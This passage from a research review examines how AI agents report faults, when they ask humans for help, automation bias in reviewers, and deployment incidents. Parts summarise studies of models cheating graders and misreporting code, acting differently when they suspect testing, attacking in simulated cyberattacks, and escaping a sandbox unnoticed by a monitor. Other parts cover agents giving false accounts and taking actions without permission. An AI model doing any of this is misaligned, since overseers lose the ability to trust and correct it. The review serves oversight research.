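To find out how often an agent's reports are right, researchers need cases in which they know the truth from another source. The test proposed earlier, which plants faults in only some runs, would provide them. Researchers should then check both whether the agent reports a fault and whether it identifies the fault correctly. If an agent blames a blurred scan when the scanner has dropped a digit, it has noticed a problem, but an engineer who cleans the glass in response won't fix it. The two measures can differ widely, as in Li and colleagues' results, where the trained model admitted to almost every hidden goal but on one task revealed only 28% of the details.

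In a 2025 experiment that Agolli describes, Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal states and asked the models about those states. Under the best conditions, the most capable models detected the inserted concept in about 20% of trials. Newer models may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will notice a change inside itself.

Testing requires many undamaged runs because false reports may be rare. An agent that makes no false reports in 80 undamaged runs could still make them in almost 4% of such runs. At that rate, an agent that reported on each of 1,000 claims a day would raise nearly 40 false alarms a day.

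Cases with known answers can reveal faults that nobody planted. The insurer could mix 50 settled claims into each day's work and compare the agent's amounts with the correct ones. If the scanner starts dropping digits, the errors will show up in those claims on the first day, whatever the agent reports. To test whether an agent can judge its own reasoning, Agolli recommends including cases where bad reasoning led to a true conclusion and cases where good reasoning about misleading inputs led to a false one. Otherwise, an agent that can only sense whether its answer is correct will appear to be judging its reasoning.

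People can check an agent's statements about its actions against logs. If the claims agent reports that it read an amount on a form, the log should show that it opened the file. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI system's *monitorability* as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

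Comparing a model's report with its code can reveal errors in the report. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) describes an automatic grader that marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. Relying on the model's own account, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong. But the code used slightly different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and the difference changed what the solution did.

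An agent's prediction of its own behaviour cannot replace a record of its actions. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in simulated cyberattacks. The model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

Logs are much weaker evidence about sincere mistakes. If a scan is damaged, the log will show that the agent opened the right file and copied the amount it saw, so the log will match the report even though both have the wrong amount. Someone can find the missing digit only by checking the paper form or asking the garage.

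Training needs to penalize false alarms, because otherwise an agent can earn the most reward by admitting to everything. A judge that scores accuracy, as in confession training, should discourage this, but it can hardly refute a vague statement like "I may have misread some amounts." Developers could require each report to name the claim and the field so that somebody can check it. When they train with planted faults, they also need to choose the size of the penalty. If reporting a real fault adds 1 to the reward, a false report subtracts 0.25 and silence changes nothing, the agent should report whenever it thinks a fault is more than 20% likely. A much heavier penalty would be a mistake when checking a scanner takes minutes, because it would teach the agent not to report faults it only suspects.

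### When the agent suspects a test

Tests with planted faults show how an agent will report faults in ordinary work only if it behaves the same way in both settings. Suppose an agent reports 90% of faults when it suspects a test and 50% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80% of test runs but only 5% of ordinary runs, it will report 82% of faults in testing and 52% in ordinary work.

Some models seem to behave differently when told they are being tested. peralice took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line at the start to tell them that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the findings tentative.

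Suspicion about a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed its performance substantially in the opposite direction.

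These findings are compatible, because peralice's added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. An agent that treats a test as a measure of honesty may report every small irregularity, while one that treats it as a measure of persistence may keep working despite a fault it would normally have flagged. Researchers can estimate this effect by planting the same fault in several runs, stating a different purpose for the test each time, and comparing the reports. If the reports differ greatly, the test is weak evidence of how the agent would report faults in ordinary work.

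Counting how often a model suspects a test doesn't show how much that suspicion changes its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, readings of the model's internal states linked its awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the results are too favourable or too harsh. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the American level within months.

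The other evidence people might use to check a model's report is also getting weaker. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. An investigator who doubts the claims agent's report can search the agent's chain of thought for a remark that the file wouldn't open, but models can now do more without writing their reasoning down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent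 models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to.

Logs of a model's actions can miss things too. AISI's researchers had models try to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. 凤凰网 adds that models sometimes performed differently when they were monitored.

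These tests measure how well a model can avoid notice when it is trying to break out. An agent that doesn't know its scanner is broken isn't hiding anything, so its logs remain good evidence of what it did. The insurer can also make its checks hard to recognise by mixing a settled claim into a day's work, where it looks like the hundreds of real ones around it. A planted fault is harder to disguise, because the agent may suspect a test if its scanner fails in the same way every month.

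## What experiments with people show about responding to a flag

An accurate flag doesn't prevent harm if the person who receives it ignores it or makes the wrong decision. A claims handler who gets a question about an unclear repair cost may study the form, accept the amount the agent suggests, or click "approve" to clear the queue. To find out what affects this choice, researchers give people the same AI output with different messages and compare their decisions. The results show that a reviewer's error rate depends partly on the flag, although the cost rule treats that rate as fixed.

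### Showing or hiding the system's answer

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti. An AI system separated photographs of animals from empty ones and deferred those it was unsure about. In the experiment, 198 paid participants each judged 80 deferred photographs. They saw no message about the AI with a quarter of the photographs. With the rest, they saw a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's answer, or both. The table shows how often participants were right. The approximate figures follow from averages the researchers reported.

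| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No note about deferral | 58.4% | about 56% |
| Note that the AI had deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

The note raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points when the AI's answer was hidden. The AI had deferred all 80 photographs, including those without a note. The researchers assigned the messages at random, so the photographs can't explain the difference. Bondi and colleagues suspect that volunteers concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult.

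Showing people the AI's answer made them less accurate because wrong answers lowered their accuracy more than right answers raised it. Without the note, a right answer raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. This is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong. The volunteers followed the AI more often when they were unsure, and they were less accurate on the photographs that the AI got wrong, even without seeing its answer.

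Showing the answer may still help when the AI is right often enough. The researchers chose photographs on which the AI was right exactly half the time, so its answers carried no useful information. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the answer would help whenever the AI was right on more than about 63% of the cases it deferred. In the earlier claims example, the agent with the lenient threshold is right on only half of the claims it refers, so it should probably hide its preferred amount. With the stricter threshold, it is right on 81%, so showing the amount might help. With either threshold, it can show the handler both amounts on the form without recommending one.

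### Putting doubt into words

A system can also give an answer and flag it as uncertain. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on four of the questions. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but...").

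| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Having the AI express doubt in the first person raised people's accuracy by almost nine points, but only to about the level of people who had no AI. On the four questions the AI got wrong, people without it were right 64.7% of the time, compared with only 33.0% for people who saw its answers with no doubt expressed.

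The evidence that first-person doubt works better than impersonal doubt is weak. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording matters, because the improvement from impersonal doubt was not statistically significant, but neither was the difference in accuracy between the two wordings. The researchers also attached the doubt at random, so it gave no clue about which answers were wrong. In the first-person group, accuracy was nearly the same on answers with doubt (75.7%) and without it (73.6%), so much of the benefit seems to have come from greater caution about the whole system. People in this group were also less willing to use the system again.

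The strength of the wording has a much larger effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". The figures were 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's", though those two phrases seem interchangeable. So if a developer lets a model choose its own phrases, chance will partly determine when people check its work.

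In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read three language models' explanations of their answers and estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.78, where guessing gives 0.5. The participants, working only from the explanations, scored about 0.59 to 0.60. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at spotting errors.

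The researchers then had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's estimates were considerably better in the cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. But participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

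The two experiments probably had different results because they used different kinds of questions. Someone who rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is left with the right one, but someone who rejects one of four options still has to choose among the other three. Steyvers and colleagues' participants mostly lacked the knowledge to do that. A flag can alert people to a doubtful answer, but they also need a way to find a better one, such as the claims handler's option of telephoning the garage.

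### Questions that lower people's guard

When an AI assistant asks for missing information, people can become less careful about checking the rest of its work. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. For half of them, an AI assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Each person then received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. In one case, the assistant asked whether the user wanted to install a smart lock themselves. It then recommended an otherwise suitable lock that would take two weeks to arrive, although the user needed it installed within one week.

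| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted sound recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions accepted more recommendations, both sound and faulty. They were about as good as the other group at telling the two apart (*d′*, the measure of discrimination used earlier, was 0.66 for them and 0.56 for the other group). The questions mainly lowered their threshold for accepting. People who answered them also felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, though their general trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's.

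The effect was strongest for the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about. People accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in one of those parts, compared with 43% when the error was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether this came from answering a question or from seeing a recommendation tailored to the answer, since the two always went together. Either way, a handler at the insurer who has just told the agent which amount is the repair cost may not notice that it copied the wrong policy number. Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems run extra checks on the parts they have asked about.

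### Requests for approval

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or permanently deleting an old timesheet. The first group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. The third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

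| How the agent got permission | Average number of requests | Overstepping actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| User decided every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model filtered the requests | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| User's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People with the filter blocked no more of the overstepping actions, even though it raised the share of requests that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%, which should have made the job easier. They also spent more time on each request, about 12 seconds instead of 8. The small difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that fewer requests led to better decisions.

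People who set their own rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an overstepping action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided everything. As in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people who had already told the system what they wanted may have looked less carefully at what it did. However, Yan assigned some later recruits only to this third group, so the comparison is not fully randomised. Some approvals may also have been sensible. In the first group, 88% of people let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overstepping but many travellers might welcome.

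### Alarm fatigue

*Alarm fatigue* is the tendency of people to respond less to warnings as the warnings become more frequent. People may tire, or they may learn that most warnings are false and reasonably stop investigating them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how people who get repeated approval requests can start reviewing them by reflex and may then disengage altogether.

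*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that a system that asks more often can therefore be less safe. In the claims example, the lenient threshold sends the handler 60 claims containing 30 errors, and the stricter one sends 240 claims containing 45. A handler who catches 90% of the errors among the 60 claims prevents 27 wrong payments. The stricter threshold prevents more only if the handler still catches over 60% of the errors when reviewing four times as many claims.

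None of these experiments shows how quickly a reviewer's catch rate falls. Yan's participants dealt with at most 18 requests in a little over two minutes, which is too short for much fatigue to develop. The evidence from longer use comes from problem reports rather than experiments. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that in 80 of them the agent had run with automatic approval. Some users had switched this on because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. These reports can't show how often automatic approval causes harm, but they show that people may respond to too many requests by turning them off.

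### Lost awareness and take-over time

A person who has been watching an automated system, or doing something else, may not know enough to take over. People who stop doing a task themselves tend to lose *situation awareness*, which is their perception and understanding of what is going on around the task.

Driving researchers measure *take-over time*, the time a driver needs to resume control from an automated car. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average of roughly three seconds, in which a car on a motorway travels about 90 metres. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking at another task. They responded sooner in urgent situations, and sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual signal. But a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the danger, so a fast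 take-over is not necessarily a good one. A remote assistant answering a question from a driverless car has even less context and may answer wrongly.

An agent's supervisor usually has more than three seconds to respond, but must reconstruct much more of what happened. A clearer summary of the agent's work can help, though it evidently doesn't guarantee better checking. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They measured effects in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. People found errors faster with the new display (0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These figures are rough because the study had only 12 participants.

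Choosing when to ask for confirmation may help more. If an agent makes a mistake at step three of a ten-step task and asks only at the end, someone may have to redo seven steps. Confirming every step avoids this but is tedious. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) proposed a model that places confirmation points where they minimise the expected total time, including the time to diagnose and repair mistakes. In a test with 48 people, this cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. These results don't show that people would catch more errors.

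### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise AI agents lose the abilities they need to supervise them. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, so people start approving them by habit. Because the agents do the underlying work, their supervisors also lose the skill needed to judge it. If developers then use these approvals as training signals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve.

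The experiments support the claim that people accept wrong outputs too readily, but they were too short to test whether supervision erodes skill over months. For evidence of that erosion, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and on what AI users say about themselves. Their prediction that careless approvals feed back into training is plausible, but they don't test it.

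One reply is that agents should treat human attention as limited and make fewer, better-timed requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence from Anthropic that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often, which suggests that people oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with this reply. They recommend reserving approval for decisions that need human judgement and letting people review related actions together.

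They disagree with the reply about whether better requests are enough. In Yan's experiment, people who got fewer and more relevant requests did not make better decisions, which gives some reason to doubt that they are, though a benefit might appear over a full working day. A more serious problem is that reducing requests to prevent fatigue can worsen the loss of awareness. A handler who sees two difficult claims a week won't tire of them, but may forget how to read the forms. Mitchell and colleagues therefore also want people to do some of the work regularly without AI. The insurer could have each handler process a few complete claims every week, including some the agent could have done alone.

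### From paid volunteers to professionals

The experimental evidence is strongest on what a flag should say. People were more accurate when they were told that the system had deferred or that it was unsure. Whether to show the system's answer depends on how often that answer is right in the cases it flags. Well-timed flags save work, but their effect on errors is less clear. The evidence is weakest on how often to flag, because a convincing test would have to vary the number of requests over weeks.

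Most of the participants were paid volunteers doing unfamiliar tasks for less than an hour, with nothing at stake if they were wrong. Professionals know more, so they may be better at correcting an answer they know is doubtful. Bondi and colleagues repeated their Serengeti photograph test with two experts. The note about deferral helped both, although the different messages did not affect them in quite the same way as the volunteers. Bondi and colleagues warn that their specific results are unlikely to hold across all datasets, uses and levels of expertise.

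But experts still show automation bias. Bondi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which wrong advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Professionals also work under pressures that a short experiment leaves out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A company might therefore be wrong to treat them as evidence that its agent can safely ask less often.

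As a more direct measure, Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the insurer's handlers caught 90% of planted errors in the morning and 60% in the late afternoon, the insurer could send them fewer claims late in the day. Those results would be better evidence about its own reviewers than any experiment with volunteers could provide.

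## What records of deployed systems show

Companies that run AI systems have records of months of ordinary work, while experiments with volunteers rarely last more than an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed records from late 2025 and early 2026 for the programming agent Claude Code. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the sessions, so they had a Claude model judge how complex each task was and why the work had stopped.

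### When Claude Code asks and when people interrupt

In 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and its questions increased faster than their interruptions as tasks became more complex.

Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Product features, such as a mode in which Claude proposes a plan before changing anything, may also affect the count. Complex tasks also contain more decisions. If one involves ten times as many decisions as a simple task and Claude asks only twice as many questions, it is asking about a smaller share of its decisions.

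The researchers also sorted the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The table shows the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
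| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The list of common reasons Claude asked for human help does not include that Claude itself was working badly. The list omits rare reasons, so Claude may sometimes have reported this. People, however, often stepped in because something seemed wrong with the agent, such as when it was slow or stuck.

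Claude probably should have asked for some of the missing context that users interrupted to supply. New users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. If both groups interrupt for similar reasons, people do so to supply context or a correction in roughly 2–3% of turns. This is only a loose guide to how often Claude fails to ask, because no agent could have known to ask about some of the things people correct, and people who don't notice a wrong guess won't interrupt.

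Experienced users also give Claude more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A wrong guess at the start of a long turn can affect everything that follows.

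Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People may intervene less because Claude needs less help or because they have stopped paying attention. The higher success rate makes the first explanation more likely, although a Claude model judged whether the tasks succeeded.

### The questions an agent didn't ask

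These figures and HiL-Bench's results can both be right, although they seem to conflict. In HiL-Bench, the leading models of spring 2026 asked about fewer than half of the gaps planted in programming tasks. Planting the gaps made it possible to count the ones each agent missed. Usage records contain the questions an agent asked, but nobody has marked the places where it should have asked and didn't.

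Suppose 100 simple tasks contain 10 gaps in all and an agent asks about 5 of them, while 100 complex tasks contain 50 gaps and it asks about 12. The share of gaps it asks about falls from 50% to 24%, and the number it fills by guessing rises from 5 to 38. The usage records still look encouraging, because they show the agent asking 2.4 times as many questions on the complex tasks.

Benchmarks that deliberately leave gaps in their tasks can't show how often programmers' ordinary requests contain gaps. To measure how often an agent fails to ask a needed question in real work, a company could ask some users for permission to review their finished sessions, then have experienced programmers list the assumptions the agent should have checked. Anthropic describes getting agents to pursue the right goals in the way users want as one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development, and says it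 depends on an agent knowing when to stop and ask.

### What users complain about

Complaints provide some evidence of missed questions, because people often describe what an agent should have asked before it acted. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents and language models from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They read posts to draw up categories of failure, used a language model to look for any they had missed, and ended with 23 categories. The model then searched all the posts for specific incidents in which an agent had carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect, and found 6,623 in 4,367 posts.

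In 276 incidents (4.2%), the agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking. One user complained that a human colleague would have paused to ask. In 81 incidents (1.2%), the agent asked for permission or input when it should have gone ahead. In a scenario the researchers based on such posts, an agent had permission to edit some files but kept presenting plans and asking for confirmation, so the user spent most of the session clicking "continue".

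Complaints about acting without asking were more than three times as common as complaints about needless questions, but this doesn't show that the failure is three times as common. People are more likely to post about a deleted database than about repeated requests for confirmation. On the other hand, users may never discover that an agent acted without permission, while they see every needless question.

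Mittal and colleagues found direct evidence that Reddit posts are a poor guide to how often failures occur. They showed each of 73 experienced users scenarios for five of the categories and asked whether they had experienced that kind of failure. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no relation to how many people in the survey had experienced it (rank correlation 0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). Only 14 to 17 people rated each category, so the survey's estimates are also rough.

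The survey is more useful for comparing the harm done by asking needlessly with the harm done by acting without asking. Participants rated needless questions at 1.9 on a five-point scale of seriousness, among the least serious failures. They considered acting without asking more serious, and also hard to notice. Across all 23 categories, the failures they thought most serious tended to be the ones they thought hardest to notice. This supports a lower threshold for asking before consequential actions, though participants judged single incidents and not the fatigue that builds up over hundreds of requests.

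In a check against human labels on 95 posts, about 95% of the failures the language model reported were real, but it missed about a third of those that people found. It may have missed a larger share in the full collection, because the researchers chose most of the 95 posts from those in which it had already found a failure.

Failures to ask for help also appear under other headings. In the largest category, with 1,017 incidents, agents kept running without making progress when they could have said they were stuck. In another 679 incidents, an agent gave a false account of what it had done. A smaller category, with 35 incidents, covers failures to adapt when circumstances changed. In the scenario for this category, an agent is processing refunds when the company replaces the security keys for its payment system. The agent mistakes the resulting errors for a temporary glitch and edits the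 refund records directly. The records then show refunds that customers never received, and no one finds the problem until a routine audit.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* analysed 695 incidents from two public AI incident databases and found that the reports rarely gave consistent information on whether an agent had needed approval or had been running in the background. Without those details, it is hard to tell whether the agent failed to ask or its owner had set it up not to.

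### When a whole service gets worse

Mittal and colleagues excluded faults in the underlying service, such as outages, but a user often can't tell these apart from an agent's own mistakes. Anthropic has published accounts of two periods in which Claude's quality declined. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) describes the first, in August and September 2025, when three faults overlapped. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. The second sometimes made the system choose characters that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third, in software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips, sometimes removed the most likely next word from the options.

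The second period, in spring 2026, affected Claude Code and related products. Engineers had lowered the default amount of reasoning, added an instruction to keep answers short, and introduced the bug described earlier, which repeatedly erased Claude's past reasoning. The table shows how long each problem lasted before engineers began to fix or reverse it.

| Problem | Began | First fix or reversal | Days |
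|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Wrong characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Most likely word sometimes dropped | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Past reasoning erased | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

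Users alerted Anthropic to the problems both times. In its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked them for detailed reports that helped it identify and isolate the faults. It opened the incident only in early September, about four weeks after the first fault began. In 2026 it started investigating in early March, but at first had difficulty distinguishing users' complaints from normal variation in feedback.

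### Why the evaluations missed it

The first fault in 2025 initially affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If it lowered the success rate on those requests from 80% to 70%, the average over all requests would have fallen by 0.08 percentage points, far too little for a test to detect. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the affected share reached 16% in the worst hour. Even then, the same drop would have lowered the average by only 1.6 points, which is less than the margin of error of about 2.5 points on a test with 1,000 tasks.

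Some users could have experienced the full ten-point drop, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server during the incident.

McAllister gives several other reasons for the delay. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, so its final answers could still pass a test. The three faults produced different symptoms on different systems, which made the complaints seem contradictory. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day a routine change sent more requests to the wrong servers, but nobody immediately connected the two.

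Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. In a comment quoted by InfoQ, software developer Mike Hearn criticised the apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of software separately, and the company's reliance on further evaluations. Both kinds of test have limits. Anthropic added a check for Thai characters in English answers, which is easy to write, but a general decline in quality has no single symptom to search for.

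The problems of 2026 arose in the products built around the model, so tests of the model alone would not have found them. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Many Anthropic employees were also using a different version of Claude Code from the one customers had. The company needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

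The instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal tests. During the investigation, the company removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One of these, an existing test that the company had not run before the release, showed a 3% drop.

Relying on customers to find faults also damages trust. Fortune (2026) reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response to their complaints. Complaints are useful only if a company can tell a real decline from the usual grumbling about any popular product, and Anthropic couldn't do so quickly.

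### Could Claude have noticed?

Claude probably had no way to notice some of these faults. Nothing in a conversation shows a model that its request went to the wrong server, and the model can't compare its answer with the one it would have given elsewhere. Claude could see the instruction to keep answers short, but it looked like any other instruction. Only a comparison of Claude's work with and without the instruction could reveal the harm.

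Other faults left traces in the text, such as a stray Thai character or an odd choice of word. A model could in principle notice these, because it reads its own earlier words as it writes. Claude's habit of recovering from isolated mistakes suggests that it often did. But correcting a mistake without reporting it hides the fault, as Bainbridge warned about automatic controllers in process plants. A claims agent that corrects a strange digit should therefore record the correction, so that someone can see whether corrections are becoming more frequent.

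The erased reasoning is a harder case because Claude had no record of what was missing. Developers could make this kind of loss visible by having the software leave a note wherever it removes reasoning. The bug also made the system reprocess text it would normally have stored, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected. An outside monitor could have measured a sudden rise in reprocessing more easily than forgetfulness.

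When engineers later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code change and the surrounding code, it found the bug, though the older Opus 4.6 did not. Finding a bug in code it has been given is much easier for a model than working out from its own behaviour that part of its history has disappeared.

### A sepsis model in the pandemic

Hospitals have met the same problem with simpler models. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, developed a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk is high. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the committee responsible for clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital had the model switched off in April 2020 because it was producing spurious alerts. Covid-19 had changed who was in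 hospital and how strongly a fever indicated bacterial sepsis.

The change extended beyond Michigan. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) examined the same model in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Daily alerts rose by 43% when the pandemic arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since many Covid patients were dangerously ill. The increase is therefore evidence of a change, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the model lost.

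The model had already been less accurate at Michigan than its developer's figures suggested. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared its scores with patient outcomes from 2018 and 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model may never have worked as well at Michigan as it did where Epic tested it, so the difference may not have been due to drift.

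The pandemic problem was relatively easy to notice because it produced more alerts, which interrupted people's work. A change that made the model miss more cases of sepsis could have produced fewer alerts, which busy staff might have welcomed. The hospital would have had to compare the model's scores with patients' later diagnoses to discover the missed cases, including the diagnoses of patients who had never triggered an alert.

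## What incident investigations show about asking and not asking

An investigation of a single incident can show what a system asked, what a person replied and what happened next. Usage records and complaints cover thousands of cases but seldom include this detail. Some of the most detailed accounts concern Waymo, whose driverless taxis routinely send questions to remote staff. The staff answer the questions but don't steer, and the car's software decides what to do with each answer.

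### The San Francisco blackout

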